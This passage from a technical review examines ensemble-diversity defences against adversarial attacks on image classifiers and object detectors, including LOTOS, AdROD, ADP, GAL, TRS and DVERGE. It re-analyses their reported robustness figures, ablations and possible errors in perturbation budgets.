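| Repulsion between weights | 85.6–85.9% | 1.63–1.66 | 91.2–91.3% | 6.36–6.61 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 84.8–84.9% | 1.72–1.75 | 91.2–91.3% | 6.89–6.95 |

On CIFAR-10, pushing the outputs apart raised the ratio by 3% to 5% and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, while pushing the weights apart did not raise the ratio. The ratio is an imperfect measure because it also rises if the members agree more on ordinary images. But the plain ensemble did best on CIFAR-10 when D'Angelo and Fortuin used the uncertainty of the ensemble's combined prediction to recognise unfamiliar images. They did not test adversarial attacks, so the results concern diversity in general, not robustness.

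*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tested a penalty closer to LOTOS. Its ensemble members share every layer except the last, and the penalty pushes their last-layer weights to be orthogonal. Weight diversity, measured as one minus the average absolute cosine between two members' weights, rose from 0.037 to 0.981, close to the maximum of 1. But this diversity carried over to the members' predictions "only partially", and an ordinary ensemble of separate networks still had orders of magnitude more variation between its members' predictions. An objective that acted directly on the predictions closed much of this gap.

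Reordering cannot explain this result, because all members receive the same features in the same order. More likely, many features carry the same information. If two features are always equal, a member with weights $(1,0)$ and another with weights $(0,1)$ give the same output. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly equal too, but an attacker can change each pixel separately. Orthogonality between first layers therefore restricts the attacker more directly than orthogonality between last layers.

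### Weight and input diversity in object detection

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested weight diversity against an attack. AdROD protects the camera system of a self-driving car, which has to find and label objects such as stop signs. For each camera frame, a second network turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of a base detector, producing ten different detectors. A diversity penalty lowers the correlation between the detectors' weights.

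Wu and colleagues create what they call functional diversity by changing each detector's input, not by penalising its outputs. Each detector shuffles the pixels within every 4×4 block of the image in its own order and learns to detect objects in the shuffled image. The shuffling changes which patterns in the original image the detector's first layer responds to, so the detectors differ at the input, where the attacker acts. It also scrambles the adversarial pattern, so not all of its benefit comes from diversity.

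In the main comparison, the attacker used the undefended base detector to design a patch for a stop sign. The attack succeeded on a frame if the system missed the sign, mislabelled it or located it poorly. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images using mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1.

| Training of the ten detectors | Attack success | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
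| Neither kind of diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Weight diversity | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

The patch fooled the single base detector on 72.8% of frames, and ten detectors without either kind of diversity were hardly safer. Weight diversity reduced attack success by 9 percentage points and functional diversity by 21, but together they reduced it by 51. Weight diversity therefore helped mainly when combined with different inputs. Strengthening the weight penalty alone soon stopped helping, while accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply.

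The size of these reductions depends on how AdROD combines its detectors. In this comparison it kept every object that at least one of the ten detectors found, so the patch had to hide the sign from all of them. A majority vote would be easier to defeat. Keeping every detection also produces more false alarms, which contributes to the lower precision in the last row. Combining the detections more selectively brought precision back to 0.541 while attack success stayed at 19.5%.

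Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the network that generates the detectors, so the attacker could design the patch against detectors of the same kind. The highest success rate was 25.7%. This was not a full white-box attack, because the attacker did not know the random numbers used to generate the ten detectors in use.

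## What the layer penalty achieves in experiments

Most of the experiments by Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues compare three ensembles: a plain one, one with every layer clipped to $C=1$, and one with both the clipping and the LOTOS penalty. The paper's headline figures compare the LOTOS ensemble with the plain one, so they include the effect of clipping alone. Comparing the LOTOS ensemble with the clipped one better measures what the penalty adds.

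Unless stated otherwise, the ensembles have three members and the attack is 50 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04. For the transfer attacks, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained six substitute networks, three plain and three clipped. They used each one to attack three ensembles of every kind and averaged the 18 results for each kind.

### Transfer attacks on standard networks

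The first table gives robust accuracy for networks that keep their batch normalisation. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Members and data | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 32.8% | 34.5% | 6.1 | 1.7 |
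| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The abstract attributes a gain of 6 percentage points to LOTOS for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clipping accounts for 4.9 of those points and the penalty for 1.1. The 1.1-point gain is not much larger than the variation reported for the two ensembles (±0.7 and ±0.9), so on its own it could be noise. But the penalty helped in all four comparisons, which makes a small real effect more likely. On unaltered images, the LOTOS ensembles were at most half a point less accurate than the clipped ones.

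### Larger gains without batch normalisation

The penalty had a much larger effect against the same kind of transfer attack on CIFAR-10 when Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which interferes with the clipping.

| Target | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 26.2% | – | 10.1 | – |
| Three ResNet-18s | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 10.0 | 5.8 |
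| Nine ResNet-18s | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% | 10.5 | 17.6 |
| Three ResNet-50s | 27.0% | 23.7% | 34.8% | −3.3 | 11.1 |

The nine-member result is the paper's best evidence for the penalty. Without the penalty, an ensemble of nine clipped networks is only 1.3 points more robust than a single clipped network, so combining clipped networks adds very little robustness by itself. With the penalty, going from three members to nine adds 12.9 points. For the larger ResNet-50s, clipping alone made the ensemble less robust, but clipping with the penalty made it more robust than using neither.

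The reason nine members do so much better than three is less clear. Under the simple voting model with independent failures, a three-member ensemble that fails on 67.8% of images has members that each fail on about 62%. A vote of nine such members would fail on about 77%, but the nine-member LOTOS ensemble failed on only 55%. One possible reason is that the members that fail can split their votes among several wrong answers, since there are ten classes. Another is that each member of the larger ensemble is trained to avoid the top directions of eight others, which may make it less like an ordinarily trained network. It might then resist the substitutes' examples simply because the substitutes come from ordinary or clipped training. Testing single LOTOS members against the same substitutes would help to separate these explanations.

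Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues do not report the nine-member ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images or any white-box result for it. A loss of accuracy on unaltered images would not show up in robust accuracy, which counts only images that the ensemble classified correctly before they were altered.

### How the substitute changes the result

The two kinds of substitute give very different results, which the averages above don't show. The next table extends the earlier comparison of substitutes to LOTOS ensembles of three ResNet-18s without batch normalisation, and gives robust accuracy instead of the transferability rate.

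| Substitute | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% | 19.7 | 4.8 |
| $C=1.5$ | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| $C=1.2$ | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| $C=1.0$ | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| $C=0.8$ | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% | −2.8 | 5.6 |

The 10-point gain from clipping is therefore an average of almost 20 points against unclipped substitutes and almost none against substitutes with $C=1$. The penalty adds between 4.8 and 7.3 points against every substitute. A sensible attacker would clip the substitute, and nearly all of the LOTOS ensemble's advantage would then come from the penalty. The headline figures do not show this point in LOTOS's favour. However, the same attacker reduces the LOTOS ensemble to 18.5%, about the same as the plain ensemble's 19.3% against an unclipped substitute.

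An attacker who knew about the defence could train a substitute ensemble with the LOTOS penalty. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues did not try this, though it would be a fairer test of a defence whose method is public.

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues varied the attack used on the substitutes. With AutoAttack, the plain, clipped and LOTOS ensembles kept 16.3%, 30.0% and 33.7%. With MORA, a white-box attack designed for ensembles, they kept 30.0%, 34.9% and 40.1%. The penalty still added 3.7 points over the clipped ensemble with AutoAttack and 5.2 points with MORA. MORA's examples transferred to all three ensembles less well than PGD's, although MORA is the stronger attack when it has access to the target. The researchers suggest that the stronger attacks fit their examples too closely to the substitute.

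### Whether the chosen directions matter

The difference between the clipped and LOTOS ensembles measures the effect of the whole penalty, and that effect need not come from orthogonality. Any extra term that links the members during training might make them differ or usefully restrain their weights.

When Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used random vectors in the penalty, transfer hardly fell, which is good evidence that the top directions matter. But a random vector usually produces a shorter output, so the two penalties probably differed in strength as well as direction. A stronger control would adjust the maximum allowed length so that both penalties pushed equally hard on the weights. The experiment also measured only transfer between members, not the robust accuracy of the whole ensemble.

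Lowering the penalty's maximum allowed length (mal) reduces transfer but also makes each member less robust. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report that LOTOS lowered transfer between members by about 20%. The loss in each member's own robustness offsets part of this benefit, which may be why a large fall in transfer produces a modest rise in robust accuracy. The paper gives whole-ensemble results only for a mal of 0.8.

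### White-box attacks on the whole ensemble

The penalty adds least when the attacker knows every member. These results are for three ResNet-18s without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10.

| White-box attack | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 21.5% | 37.4% | 39.9% | 15.9 | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | 18.9% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
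| MORA | 18.2% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 12.8 | 1.4 |

Clipping accounts for about 90% of the total gain under MORA and nearly as much under the other two attacks. The penalty's contribution exceeds the reported variation, so it is probably real, but it shrinks as the attack gets stronger.

We would expect this, because a white-box attacker can look for an input change that shifts every member's output at once, as in the two-layer examples. Clipping limits how strongly each member responds to a change in any direction, so it also helps against this attack.

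Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues treat white-box attacks as a worst case that is unrealistic in most situations. This is reasonable when a model's owner keeps the weights secret, but less so when the developers publish them. A robustness gain that depends on secrecy can also disappear if the weights leak.

### Combining LOTOS with other ensemble defences

The abstract's second headline figure, a gain of 10.7 points, comes from adding LOTOS to TRS, which trains members to have less similar input gradients and smoother losses. The table gives results for transfer attacks on networks with batch normalisation, and its last column gives accuracy on unaltered images for TRS alone and with LOTOS.

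| Members and data | TRS | TRS, clipped | TRS with LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 5.6 | 94.4% → 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 12.3% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 73.3% → 67.2% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 32.9% | 35.3% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 94.7% → 93.2% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 23.2% | 23.7% | 24.3% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 72.6% → 66.8% |

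With TRS, the penalty accounts for slightly more than half of each gain, a larger share than without TRS. The two methods seem to reinforce each other for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the penalty adds 5.6 points with TRS and only 1.1 without it. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues do not explain why. The gains for DLA on CIFAR-100 are too small to distinguish from the reported variation.

On CIFAR-100, adding TRS to LOTOS seems to do more harm than good. A ResNet-18 ensemble with LOTOS alone has a robust accuracy of 20.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 76.6%. Adding TRS raises robust accuracy by half a point but lowers ordinary accuracy by more than nine points. Multiplying the two accuracies gives a rough estimate of the share of all images still classified correctly after the attack, which is about 15.5% for LOTOS alone and 13.9% for the combination.

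Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also ran MORA as a white-box attack on ResNet-18 ensembles that combined LOTOS with either TRS or DVERGE. DVERGE trains each member to resist the features that fool the others.

| Base method | Alone | Clipped | With LOTOS | Added by clipping | Added by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 10.3% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DVERGE | 19.7% | 26.8% | 29.2% | 7.1 | 2.4 |

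The stated improvements of 4.2 and 9.5 points again come mostly from clipping. In the same test, an ensemble with LOTOS but neither TRS nor DVERGE kept 16.8%, more than TRS alone and less than DVERGE alone. DVERGE takes 14.3 times as long to train as a plain ensemble, compared with 2.4 times for LOTOS.

The 16.8% is about half of the 32.4% that a LOTOS ensemble kept under MORA in the previous white-box tests. The networks in those earlier tests had no batch normalisation, which probably explains much of the gap. The attack settings may also differ, because for the later test Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used the settings recommended in the MORA paper and did not restate the budget.

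### Combining LOTOS with adversarial training

The penalty helps much less when the ensembles are adversarially trained. Under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 ensembles had a robust accuracy of 60.1% when plain, 60.9% when clipped and 61.7% with LOTOS. Clipping and the penalty each added 0.8 points, but the reported variation is about one point or more for each ensemble, so neither gain is clear. The gains were slightly larger for the DLA ensembles, which had 59.6%, 61.2% and 62.7%, respectively.

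Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report a much more striking figure under MORA, where LOTOS with adversarial training kept 49.5%, 29.8 points more than DVERGE alone for about the same training time. But they give no MORA result for adversarial training without LOTOS, so the comparison cannot show that LOTOS contributed anything. LOTOS added little under transfer attacks, so adversarial training probably accounts for nearly all of the 49.5%.

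### Noise that nobody designed as an attack

LOTOS also helped against ordinary image corruption. On a standard benchmark with 12 kinds of corruption, ResNet-18 ensembles without batch normalisation averaged 58.0% accuracy when plain, 65.9% when clipped and 67.9% with LOTOS.

| Corruption | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Impulse noise | 27.0% | 37.8% | 44.5% |
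| Shot noise | 42.9% | 60.1% | 64.5% |
| Speckle noise | 45.8% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| Motion blur | 71.2% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| Fog | 77.5% | 64.9% | 63.3% |

Almost 90% of the penalty's total gain comes from the first four rows, in which random noise changes individual pixels. The penalty made little difference to accuracy on blurred images, and both clipping and the penalty lowered accuracy on foggy ones. Fog mostly reduces an image's contrast, which may make classification harder for a network that responds weakly to small differences. That explanation is a guess, but the results suggest that the penalty protects against fine-grained changes more than against corruption in general.

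### How strong the attacks were

The plain ensemble's 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack is unusually high for a budget of 0.04. The standard network that Crawford and colleagues attacked kept almost none of its accuracy at 8/255. The undefended ResNet-18 that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested in the FastClip paper raises the same doubt, although at a budget of only 0.02. Removing batch normalisation may have made the plain ensemble somewhat more robust, but the FastClip ResNet-18 still had it.

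One possible explanation is that the attack code applied the limit of 0.04 after normalising the images. Developers usually normalise images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The real limit would then be 0.008 to 0.01, or 2 to 2.5 steps out of 255. An undefended network might well keep a fifth of its accuracy under an attack of that size. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues do not state at which stage they applied the limit.

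Two other results fit this explanation. PGD, AutoAttack and MORA left the plain ensemble with similar accuracy, between 18.2% and 21.5%. A small perturbation budget explains this better than one badly tuned attack would. Adversarial training also lowered the ResNet-18 ensemble's ordinary accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 95.3% to 93.1%, while the robust networks in Bunzel's comparison lost 7.59 points on average. This evidence is circumstantial, but rerunning the released code and checking the budget in pixel values would settle the question.

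Such a mistake would affect all three ensembles, so comparisons between them could still be fair. But the figures would come from much weaker attacks than they appear to, and would not be comparable with results at 8/255 from other papers. Under transfer attacks, the penalty's benefit grew with the stated budget, from 4.9 points at 0.02 to 5.8 at 0.04 and 7.4 at 0.08.

The results for other norms are harder to explain. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues repeated the transfer attack with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, also set to 0.04. In Euclidean length, this $\ell_2$ budget is about 55 times tighter than the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the $\ell_1$ budget is tighter still. Changes this small should hardly ever fool an ensemble. Yet the clipped ensemble's robust accuracy was 17.9% under both, lower than its 26.4% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the LOTOS ensemble's was only about 22%.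 Rescaled images cannot explain this. The attack may have measured these budgets in different units, and until someone checks, the figures are not good evidence about $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ robustness.

### What robust accuracy means in the transfer tests

The paper gives two definitions of robust accuracy under transfer attack. The first is accuracy on altered images whose originals the ensemble classified correctly. The second is one minus the transferability rate, which also excludes images on which the attack failed to fool the substitute model.

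The difference can be large. Suppose the substitute and the ensemble both classify 1,000 images correctly, and the attack then fools the substitute on 600 of them and the ensemble on 440 of those 600. Robust accuracy is 160 out of 600, or 27%, by the second definition. If the ensemble still classifies the other 400 images correctly, robust accuracy is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%, by the first.

Under the second definition, the transfer figures cover only images that fooled the substitute. These images are easier to attack, so the figures are not comparable with the white-box figures. This would explain why the ensembles seem to do better against white-box PGD than against transferred PGD examples (37.4% compared with 26.4% for the clipped ensemble, and 39.9% compared with 32.2% for LOTOS). If the figures were comparable, this gap would usually suggest that the white-box attack had missed adversarial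 examples that exist, because an attacker who knows the whole ensemble could always use the transferred examples and should never do worse with a good white-box attack.

Counting only images on which the attack fools the substitute would also help explain why robust accuracy falls so little as the budget grows. For LOTOS, it drops only from 33.1% to 28.1% when the stated budget rises from 0.02 to 0.08. A larger budget fools the substitute on harder images, which are then counted for the first time. Reporting accuracy over the whole test set would remove both problems.

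### Replication and other kinds of model

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results, and LOTOS does not seem to have been tested on transformers or on images larger than those in CIFAR. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation presents the method again as part of a wider study of machine unlearning, but it comes from the same lead researcher. In their slides, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that, in the published experiments, LOTOS helps ensembles of mixed designs less than ensembles of one design.

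The closest test on a transformer, in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, did not involve attacks. It attached 32 small classifiers to the language model DistilBERT, kept the model's own weights fixed, and trained the classifiers to sort messages from five newsgroups. Pushing the classifiers' weights to be orthogonal did not reduce accuracy, and it made their disagreement a better sign that a document was abnormal, raising the detection score for documents with shuffled words from 0.825 to 0.881. An orthogonality penalty can therefore be useful on top of a transformer, but the experiment did not test whether penalising overlap inside the transformer's own layers would make an ensemble harder to fool.

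For image classifiers, the most useful replication would test the nine-member ensemble against a white-box attacker, who knows all its weights, with the perturbation budget checked in pixel values. The penalty's largest gain, 17.6 points, comes from this ensemble, which has been tested only against transfer attacks. With three members, a white-box attacker reduced the penalty's gain from 5.8 points to between 1.4 and 2.5.

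## Making predictions, gradients or features differ instead

The penalty in LOTOS, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, compares weights, but networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Earlier methods, most of them from 2019 to 2021, compared something closer to the members' behaviour, such as their predictions, input gradients or the features they rely on. Nearly all of these methods need training images as well as weights to compute the penalty, which usually makes training slower.

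### Predictions for the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained members to disagree about the wrong answers while agreeing on the right one. They called the method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). For each training image, ADP takes the class probabilities from member $k$, removes the one for the true class, and rescales the rest into a vector $\tilde F^k$ of length one. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, the diversity of the ensemble is

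$$D = \det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M) .$$

This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. Probabilities cannot be negative, so two members' vectors are perpendicular only if no wrong class gets probability from both members. With ten classes there are nine wrong ones, so at most nine members can be fully diverse in this sense.

Suppose an attack leaves each of three members with a 40% probability for the true class and 60% for one wrong class, so each member alone is wrong. If they all give the 60% to the same wrong class, that class also averages 60%, and the ensemble is wrong too. If they give it to three different wrong classes, each of those averages 20% while the true class still averages 40%, so the ensemble is right. To make the ensemble wrong, the attacker would have to push the true class below 25% in every member,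 instead of below 50%.

The training loss adds up the members' classification losses $\ell_k$ and subtracts two terms,

$$L = \sum_{k} \ell_k - \alpha H(\bar F) - \beta \log D ,$$

where $\bar F$ is the averaged prediction and $H$ is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The entropy term is essential. Pang and colleagues prove that if $\alpha = 0$ and the networks can produce any output, the best solution is for every member to give the true class a probability of 1, just as it would be without the penalty. The diversity term depends only on how each member divides its leftover probability among the wrong classes, so it does nothing to stop the leftover from shrinking to zero.

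ADP adds little computation, because each training step needs only one small determinant per image, with as many rows as there are members. Its main weakness is that it uses only predictions for unaltered images, so two members can favour different wrong classes on the original image and still move towards the same one under attack. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that 60% to 70% of adversarial examples still transferred between the members of a three-member ADP ensemble at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. They also saw a sign of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.02, an ensemble of eight kept 4.9% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 0.4% against transferred examples, although the transfer test was stricter because it tried 30 altered versions of each image. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025) addresses ADP's reliance on unaltered images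 by making predictions orthogonal on adversarial examples.

### Input gradients

An attacker follows the input gradient, so a more direct approach is to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, worked out what this could achieve for two networks. Let $p_F$ and $p_G$ be the probabilities that the networks give to the true class. A small step that lowers $p_F$ as fast as possible changes the other network's probability to about

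$$p_G(x - \varepsilon \nabla p_F) \approx p_G(x) - \varepsilon\, \nabla p_F \cdot \nabla p_G .$$

If the gradients are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the attack has no effect on $G$ for very small steps. But an attacker can still step in a direction midway between the two gradients, so Adam and colleagues conclude that perpendicular gradients can at most double the perturbation needed. In Euclidean length, the factor is only 1.4, as calculated earlier.

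They therefore also tried training the gradients to point in opposite directions. Any small step along a mixture of two opposite gradients of equal length that lowers one network's confidence then raises the other's. This cannot work fully for larger ensembles. If $N$ unit vectors all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, the squared length of their sum is $N + N(N-1)c$. A squared length cannot be negative, so

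$$c \ge -\frac{1}{N-1} .$$

The lowest cosine that every pair of members' gradients can share is $-0.5$ for three members and $-0.125$ for nine. At this limit the gradients cancel out, so no small step can raise every member's loss. However, an attacker can defeat a majority vote of three by fooling two members. A step midway between two members' gradients raises each of their losses half as fast as a direct attack on that member would.

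Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, extended the idea to ensembles of any size. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) starts from the cosine between the gradients of each pair of members. They wanted to lower the largest cosine in the ensemble, but a maximum is hard to minimise by gradient descent, so they used a smooth substitute:

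$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x \ell_a, \nabla_x \ell_b)\big) .$$

The training loss is the members' average classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this quantity. The substitute is rough because cosines only range from $-1$ to $1$. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 2.2 times the weight of a pair with a cosine of 0, whereas a true maximum would give it all the weight. Among the 36 pairs in an ensemble of nine, such a pair would get only about 6% of the total weight if the other cosines were zero. GAL therefore behaves more like an average than a maximum, and one pair can stay aligned while the total is low. Yang and colleagues found such a pair even in an ensemble of three, where more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between two of the members.

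Lowering GAL requires computing every member's input gradient at each training step, then differentiating it with respect to the weights. These second derivatives are slow to compute. ReLU also causes a problem because its slope is zero for negative inputs, so many entries of the input gradient are zero and training can't adjust them. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs.

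The tests used ensembles of five networks and transfer attacks from another ensemble of the same design. For ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the most successful attack at a perturbation budget of 0.03 left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. The gains in robustness are large, but they only apply to attackers who do not know the ensemble's weights.

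*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* applied a similar penalty to a single network. The abstract describes making the network's internal representation orthogonal to another's, but the penalty acts on input gradients. Training starts with a finished reference network and adds to the new network's loss

$$\gamma \, \frac{\nabla_x \ell_{\text{ref}}}{\|\nabla_x \ell_{\text{ref}}\|} \cdot \frac{\nabla_x \ell_{\text{new}}}{\|\nabla_x \ell_{\text{new}}\|} .$$

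As written, this term is lowest when the gradients are opposite, not perpendicular, although in the experiments the average cosine stopped just above zero. Adam and colleagues avoided the problem by squaring the cosine.

Pairs of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same design had average gradient cosines of 0.38 for VGG-11, an image classifier without residual blocks, 0.13 for ResNet-20 and 0.15 for ResNet-32. These are far above the 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between different designs on ImageNet, so an ensemble of identical designs has more alignment for a penalty to remove. The penalty brought all three cosines below 0.01 and lowered accuracy by between 3.4 and 5.5 percentage points. Against a transfer attack at a budget of 0.05, the reported improvement over an ordinary retrained network was 55.8% for VGG-11, 22.4% for ResNet-20 and 17.4% for ResNet-32. The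 paper suggests that residual connections helped the attack on the ResNets. But the VGG-11s also started with the most aligned gradients, so they had the most room to improve.

The penalty separates the new network from only one reference network, while an attacker can train any substitute. Training with the penalty is also slow, taking about 70 hours on ImageNet compared with about three for fine-tuning the reference.

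### Smoothness as well as orthogonality

Gradients that are perpendicular at an image may not stay perpendicular a short distance away. Consider two members whose losses near an image depend on two pixel values as follows, leaving out constants:

$$\ell_F = x_1, \qquad \ell_G = x_2 + 10x_1^2 .$$

At the image, where $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are perpendicular. But an attack on $F$ that moves 0.3 along $x_1$ raises $F$'s loss by 0.3 and $G$'s by 0.9. If the coefficient were 0.5 instead of 10, $G$'s loss would rise by only 0.045.

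*TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, responds to this problem by penalising sharp changes in the loss as well as aligned gradients. For each pair of members the penalty is

$$\lambda_a \big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\big| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \Big( \|\nabla_{\hat x}\, \ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\, \ell_G\|_2 \Big) .$$

The maximum is reached at the nearby point where the members' gradients are longest. In the example, $G$'s gradient has length 1 at the image but about 6.1 at the end of the step, so a penalty computed only at the image would miss this increase. Each training step uses PGD to search for this point, then needs second derivatives to reduce both parts of the penalty.

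The absolute value makes the cosine term smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. *TRS* rejects opposite gradients because they would make the members contradict each other. This is reasonable, because a change that makes a cat look more like a cat should lower every member's loss, and opposite gradients make that impossible. Adam and colleagues were right that opposite gradients resist a small joint attack better, but perpendicular gradients conflict less with learning the task.

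The cosine term alone did not protect the ensemble, which kept 0.0% accuracy under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length at each training image raised this to 15.7%, and the full method reached 50.5%. The comparison omits an ensemble with only the smoothness term, so it does not show how much the cosine term adds once the losses are smooth. Shorter gradients also make each member more robust on its own, as clipping does, so diversity does not account for all of the gain.

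According to the transfer bounds in *TRS*, smoothness mainly makes transfer depend more closely on the angle between the members' gradients. It should therefore reduce transfer between members with perpendicular gradients, and could increase it between members with aligned ones. This is consistent with the finding that clipping raises transfer, because clipping does not separate the gradients.

### Fragile features

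DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' method, targets the shared fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. It trains each ensemble member to ignore those features that the other members rely on.

The procedure starts with two unrelated training images, for example a frog $x$ and a truck $x_s$. It then changes the truck slightly until one of member $j$'s hidden layers responds as it does to the frog:

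$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $f_j^l$ is the output of layer $l$ in member $j$. The result still looks like a truck to a person, but it contains what member $j$ treats as signs of a frog. Every other member $i$ then trains on this image with the label "truck", by minimising

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \ell_i\big(x'_j,\, y_s\big) ,$$

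where $y_s$ is the truck's label. Yang and colleagues first considered maximising the other members' loss for the label "frog", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge.

DVERGE starts with ordinary trained networks as its members. In each epoch it picks a layer at random, and for each batch it uses ten steps of PGD to make a set of altered images from every member. Each member then takes one training step on the images made from all the others. Unlike in adversarial training, members never train on images made from themselves, so each can keep some fragile features of its own and the accuracy they bring. Because the members exchange images rather than weights, they can have different architectures. Two members that differ only in the order or scaling of their hidden units still count as copies, because an image that fools one will fool the other.

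DVERGE reduced transfer far more than the earlier methods. In an ensemble of three ResNet-20s, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ensemble. Despite the low transfer, the ensemble was not robust, and a white-box attack at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%.

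Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the same gap for transfer attacks. They varied the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ used to make the training images and tested three-member ensembles on adversarial examples made against ordinary substitute ensembles. They counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 altered versions correctly.

| Budget for training images | Transfer between members | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under outside transfer attack |
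|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8–10% | 92.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.07 | 3–6% | 91.4% | 53.2% |

Transfer between members was already low at the smaller training budget, yet the ensemble had almost no protection against outside examples. At the larger budget, transfer fell by only a few points while accuracy under attack rose by 49 points, so something else must explain most of the rise. One possible explanation is that larger changes to the training images make each member more robust to the features that ordinary networks share.

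The choice of layer also affects the members' individual robustness. When Yang and colleagues used only the layer at the end of the network's first third, the ensemble was 39.3% accurate under a white-box attack at 0.01, compared with 31.0% when they used the one at the end of the last third. Attacks transferred less between members with the deeper layer, but each member was easier to fool directly.

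In a larger ensemble, DVERGE can leave some pairs of members vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. With five members and a training budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made against one member also fooled another, and 48% transferred in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and used a smaller training budget for ensembles of five and eight. Attackers also do better if they know the method. When the substitute models were also DVERGE ensembles, the three-member ensemble's accuracy under transfer attack at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell to 23.8%, from an average of 51.0% over three runs.

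### The sensitive directions of a whole network

The closest relative of a layer penalty compares the networks' Jacobians. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value, so for a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

Near a given image $x$, the whole network acts like a single layer whose matrix is the Jacobian $J(x)$. The top right-singular vector of $J(x)$ corresponds to the direction that LOTOS compares in each layer. Unlike a layer's matrix, the Jacobian combines all the layers and can change from image to image.

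Comparing Jacobians detects copies even if they have different weights, because two networks that differ only in the order or scaling of their hidden units have the same Jacobian for every input.

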